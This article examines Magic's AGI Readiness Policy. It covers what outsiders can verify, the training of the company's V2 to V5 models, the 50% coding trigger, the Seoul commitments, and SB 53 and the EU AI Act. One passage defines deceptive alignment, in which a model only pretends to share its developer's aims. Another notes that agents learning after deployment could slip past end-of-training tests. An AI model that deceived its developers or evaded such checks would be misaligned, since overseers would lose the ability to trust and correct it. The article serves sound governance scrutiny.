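SaferAI scored Magic's written policy. It is harder to check whether Magic has followed it, because most of the relevant information, including the coding scores, goes to the company's directors under the policy. The public should get a full description of Magic's mitigations "by the time we complete our policy implementation". That phrase gives no date, and Magic decides when the implementation is complete.

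Magic could therefore follow its policy for years without outsiders learning anything. Some other companies promised more. In the version of its policy that METR quotes, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures, and to periodically publish information about internal reports of noncompliance. OpenAI says that for major releases it will publish the scope of its tests, what they found and why it decided to deploy the model. If either company failed to publish, outsiders would at least know.

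### What an outsider could check

Some of Magic's promises are specific enough that outside evidence could show whether the company kept them. Web and news searches up to December 2026 found no public report of an expanded policy, results from dangerous capability evaluations, or a statement on compliance.

| Promise | Evidence that would settle it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Add dangerous capability evaluations and planned mitigations to the policy once a model passes 50% | The model's score and an expanded policy | Neither found, though Magic plans an update |
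| Halt development if the evaluations aren't ready by then | The dates of the score and of the finished evaluations | No public report found |
| Test any model beyond the coding frontier before releasing it | Test results published with the model | No sign that Magic has released such a model |
| Describe a full set of mitigations | The description | Two examples, from 2024 |
| Appoint someone to report to the board every quarter | A name, or confirmation from a director | No name in Magic's latest research update |
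| Get board approval and outside advice before raising the 50% threshold | A revised policy or a record of the decision | No public report of a change found |

Magic says in a footnote to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from 8 September, that it plans to release an updated AGI Readiness Policy. The new version will cover "deployment gates", Magic's approach to alignment research, and safety requirements during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Magic gives no publication date.

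Deployment gates could replace the undefined promise to proceed "in a safe manner" with conditions that someone could check. The rules for reinforcement learning could serve as the guidelines Magic promised for testing models during training. The footnote doesn't mention dangerous capability evaluations or the security of model weights, both central to the original policy, but it is only one sentence long, so the omission may not mean much.

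### The models Magic has trained

Magic is still active, though someone who looked only at its announced models might not think so. LLM Reference, a website that tracks AI models, checked its entry for Magic on 1 December 2026 and still listed LTM-2-mini, from August 2024, as the company's latest. That model's main feature is a context window of 100 million tokens, which means it can take in an enormous amount of text or code at once. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

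In its September update, Magic describes a series of models called V2 to V5. V2 dates from late 2024, V3 from early 2026, V4 from July and V5 from September. Magic says that its first attempts to train larger models "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", so it spent time building a more stable foundation, which explains the long gap after V2.

Magic says it is probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models, and that its largest V5 run cost about $4 million. It hasn't released V5, and says only that it looks forward to "releasing the thing".

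Magic's published results mainly cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. On private code, the largest V5 model needed 0.194 bits to predict each byte (lower is better). Magic compared it with four models that have downloadable weights, and the best of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro, needed 0.202. Magic estimates that the V5 method could match DeepSeek's result with about 1/48 of the computing power.

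Magic also tested its models' knowledge in 167 domains. When choosing training data, it favours software engineering and AI research over subjects such as local news. So the company is measuring and deliberately increasing its models' knowledge of AI research, one of its four Covered Threat Models. The update contains no test of whether V5 could replace a senior researcher, carry out a cyberattack, copy itself or help with a biological weapon.

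### Whether a model has passed the trigger

The update gives no LiveCodeBench score for any Magic model, so outsiders cannot tell directly whether one has passed the 50% threshold. The best AI models have scored above that threshold for nearly two years. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported a score of about 66% for DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone could download, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

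V5 could probably pass the coding test with some further training. R1 passed it comfortably, although DeepSeek built R1 on a much older base model than V4 Pro, and V5 predicts code better than V4 Pro. Magic also gave V5 a short course of reinforcement learning in mathematics, then tested it on 400 private competition problems. V5 solved 72%, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 75% for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Skill in mathematics doesn't guarantee skill in programming, but it would be surprising if a model that reached this level with little training failed the coding test.

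Magic may not have given V5 the equivalent training in code yet. It warns that models fresh from pretraining are very sensitive to prompt wording, which makes any test of their written answers, such as LiveCodeBench, unreliable. A V5 model could therefore score below 50% at the end of pretraining and well above it a few weeks later. The policy requires Magic to check scores "at the end of a training run" but doesn't specify whether that means pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. The difference could determine whether Magic already owes the public a fuller policy.

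The policy's other coding trigger, a clear lead over public models on Magic's private benchmarks, is less likely to have been met. V5 beat other companies' models at predicting private code, but Magic could compare it only with open-weight models because the base models for Claude, Gemini and GPT aren't openly available. On the mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and Claude 5.1 scored 98%, far ahead of V5. Magic points out that these models had presumably had much more reinforcement learning, but the gap suggests that V5 wasn't at the frontier in September.

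Magic's next plans also pose a problem for a policy that relies on tests at the end of training. The company wants to train agents that "keep learning after deployment" by drawing on a long context. Such an agent could become more capable at a task without a new training run, and so without triggering the policy's tests.

### What the silence could mean

Magic may have had nothing to report for most of the period since July 2024. V2 was a small model, and the larger models that followed kept failing in training. If no model passed 50% before 2026, Magic didn't yet have to expand its policy.

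That explanation is weaker for 2026. If V3 or V4 passed the threshold, Magic should have finished the policy before substantially developing its models further. But it went on to train V5, which by Magic's own measure uses computing power 24 times as efficiently as V4. That almost certainly counts as substantial development. Whether Magic broke its promise depends on the models' scores, which aren't public, though its board should have them.

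Magic might also have responded privately by telling its directors, pausing, and running the tests, though it would still have to publish an expanded policy.

The board could also have raised the threshold, and Magic could point to the many public models that have passed 50% as justification. The clauses that METR quotes don't require Magic to announce such a change. Anthropic, by contrast, promised to update its public policy before any change took effect and to record the differences in a change log. Stelling and colleagues argue that without such a log, outsiders can't easily tell a justified revision from a weakened commitment.

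Until September, it was reasonable to suspect that the policy had lapsed, as voluntary promises at small companies sometimes do. The footnote makes this less likely, because a company that had abandoned its policy would have little reason to announce an update to it. Most plausibly, Magic either doesn't think a finished training run has passed the threshold or regards the coming update as its response. Publishing one coding score, with the date of the test, would largely settle the question.

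### The Seoul commitments

Magic has also made promises to governments by joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and Magic is one of four that joined later. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, records that the four were added on 7 February 2025. Magic had already met the most visible requirement by then, because it had published its policy.

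The Seoul text goes further than Magic's policy by explicitly covering deployment, which METR didn't credit Magic's policy with doing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that signatories agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. They also agree to be public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. A short statement that no model had yet reached the trigger would hardly reveal such information, so Magic's silence fits poorly with the spirit of that commitment.

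The commitments are voluntary, and signatories can ignore them without legal penalty. By November 2025, eight of the twenty still hadn't published a framework, though Magic had.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded the signatories at the February 2025 deadline for publishing frameworks. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, which carries the group's press release, the highest grade was Anthropic's B-, so Magic can't have done better. The Midas Project praised companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity, model autonomy and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Magic's threat models cover the first three. Like SaferAI's scores, though, the grades are for what companies published.

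### The law in California and Europe

California's SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. Under Magic's policy, a court could decide fairly easily whether a model scored above 50% and whether Magic then adopted an expanded policy, but it would struggle to decide whether a risk had passed an undefined "red-line".

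The question has no practical effect for now, because the law almost certainly doesn't apply to Magic. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Magic's largest listed run, V3, used about 3.85 × 10²⁴, roughly a twenty-sixth of that. The estimate leaves out some of the computation for processing long texts, but Magic says this is a minority of the total, so including it would less than double the figure. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. That seems very unlikely for a small company that hasn't yet released its main product.

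The law's reporting duties therefore don't apply to Magic either. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Magic reports to its board at the same interval. The law's protections for employees who disclose a catastrophic danger also apply at smaller developers, but only those that have trained a model above the computing threshold.

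Magic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't generally give the public a right to sue to enforce the policy. In Delaware, for example, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance profit against the public purpose.

The EU's AI Act is closer to applying. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs stricter oversight, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. V3 used a little over a third of that. The largest V5 run used 1.63 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times as many as the previous V5 run. Another tenfold increase would put Magic above the European threshold but well below California's.

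If Magic then offered the model in Europe, it could sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complied with the Act. Magic doesn't mention the Code in its September update. The Code's terms, as METR quotes them, would require much that the 2024 policy lacks. Magic would need measurable risk levels instead of illustrative ones, and state-of-the-art capability elicitation in its tests. It would also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on its most capable model and update that report at least every six months. The AI Office would be the first body outside the company with a right to regular information about what Magic's models can do.
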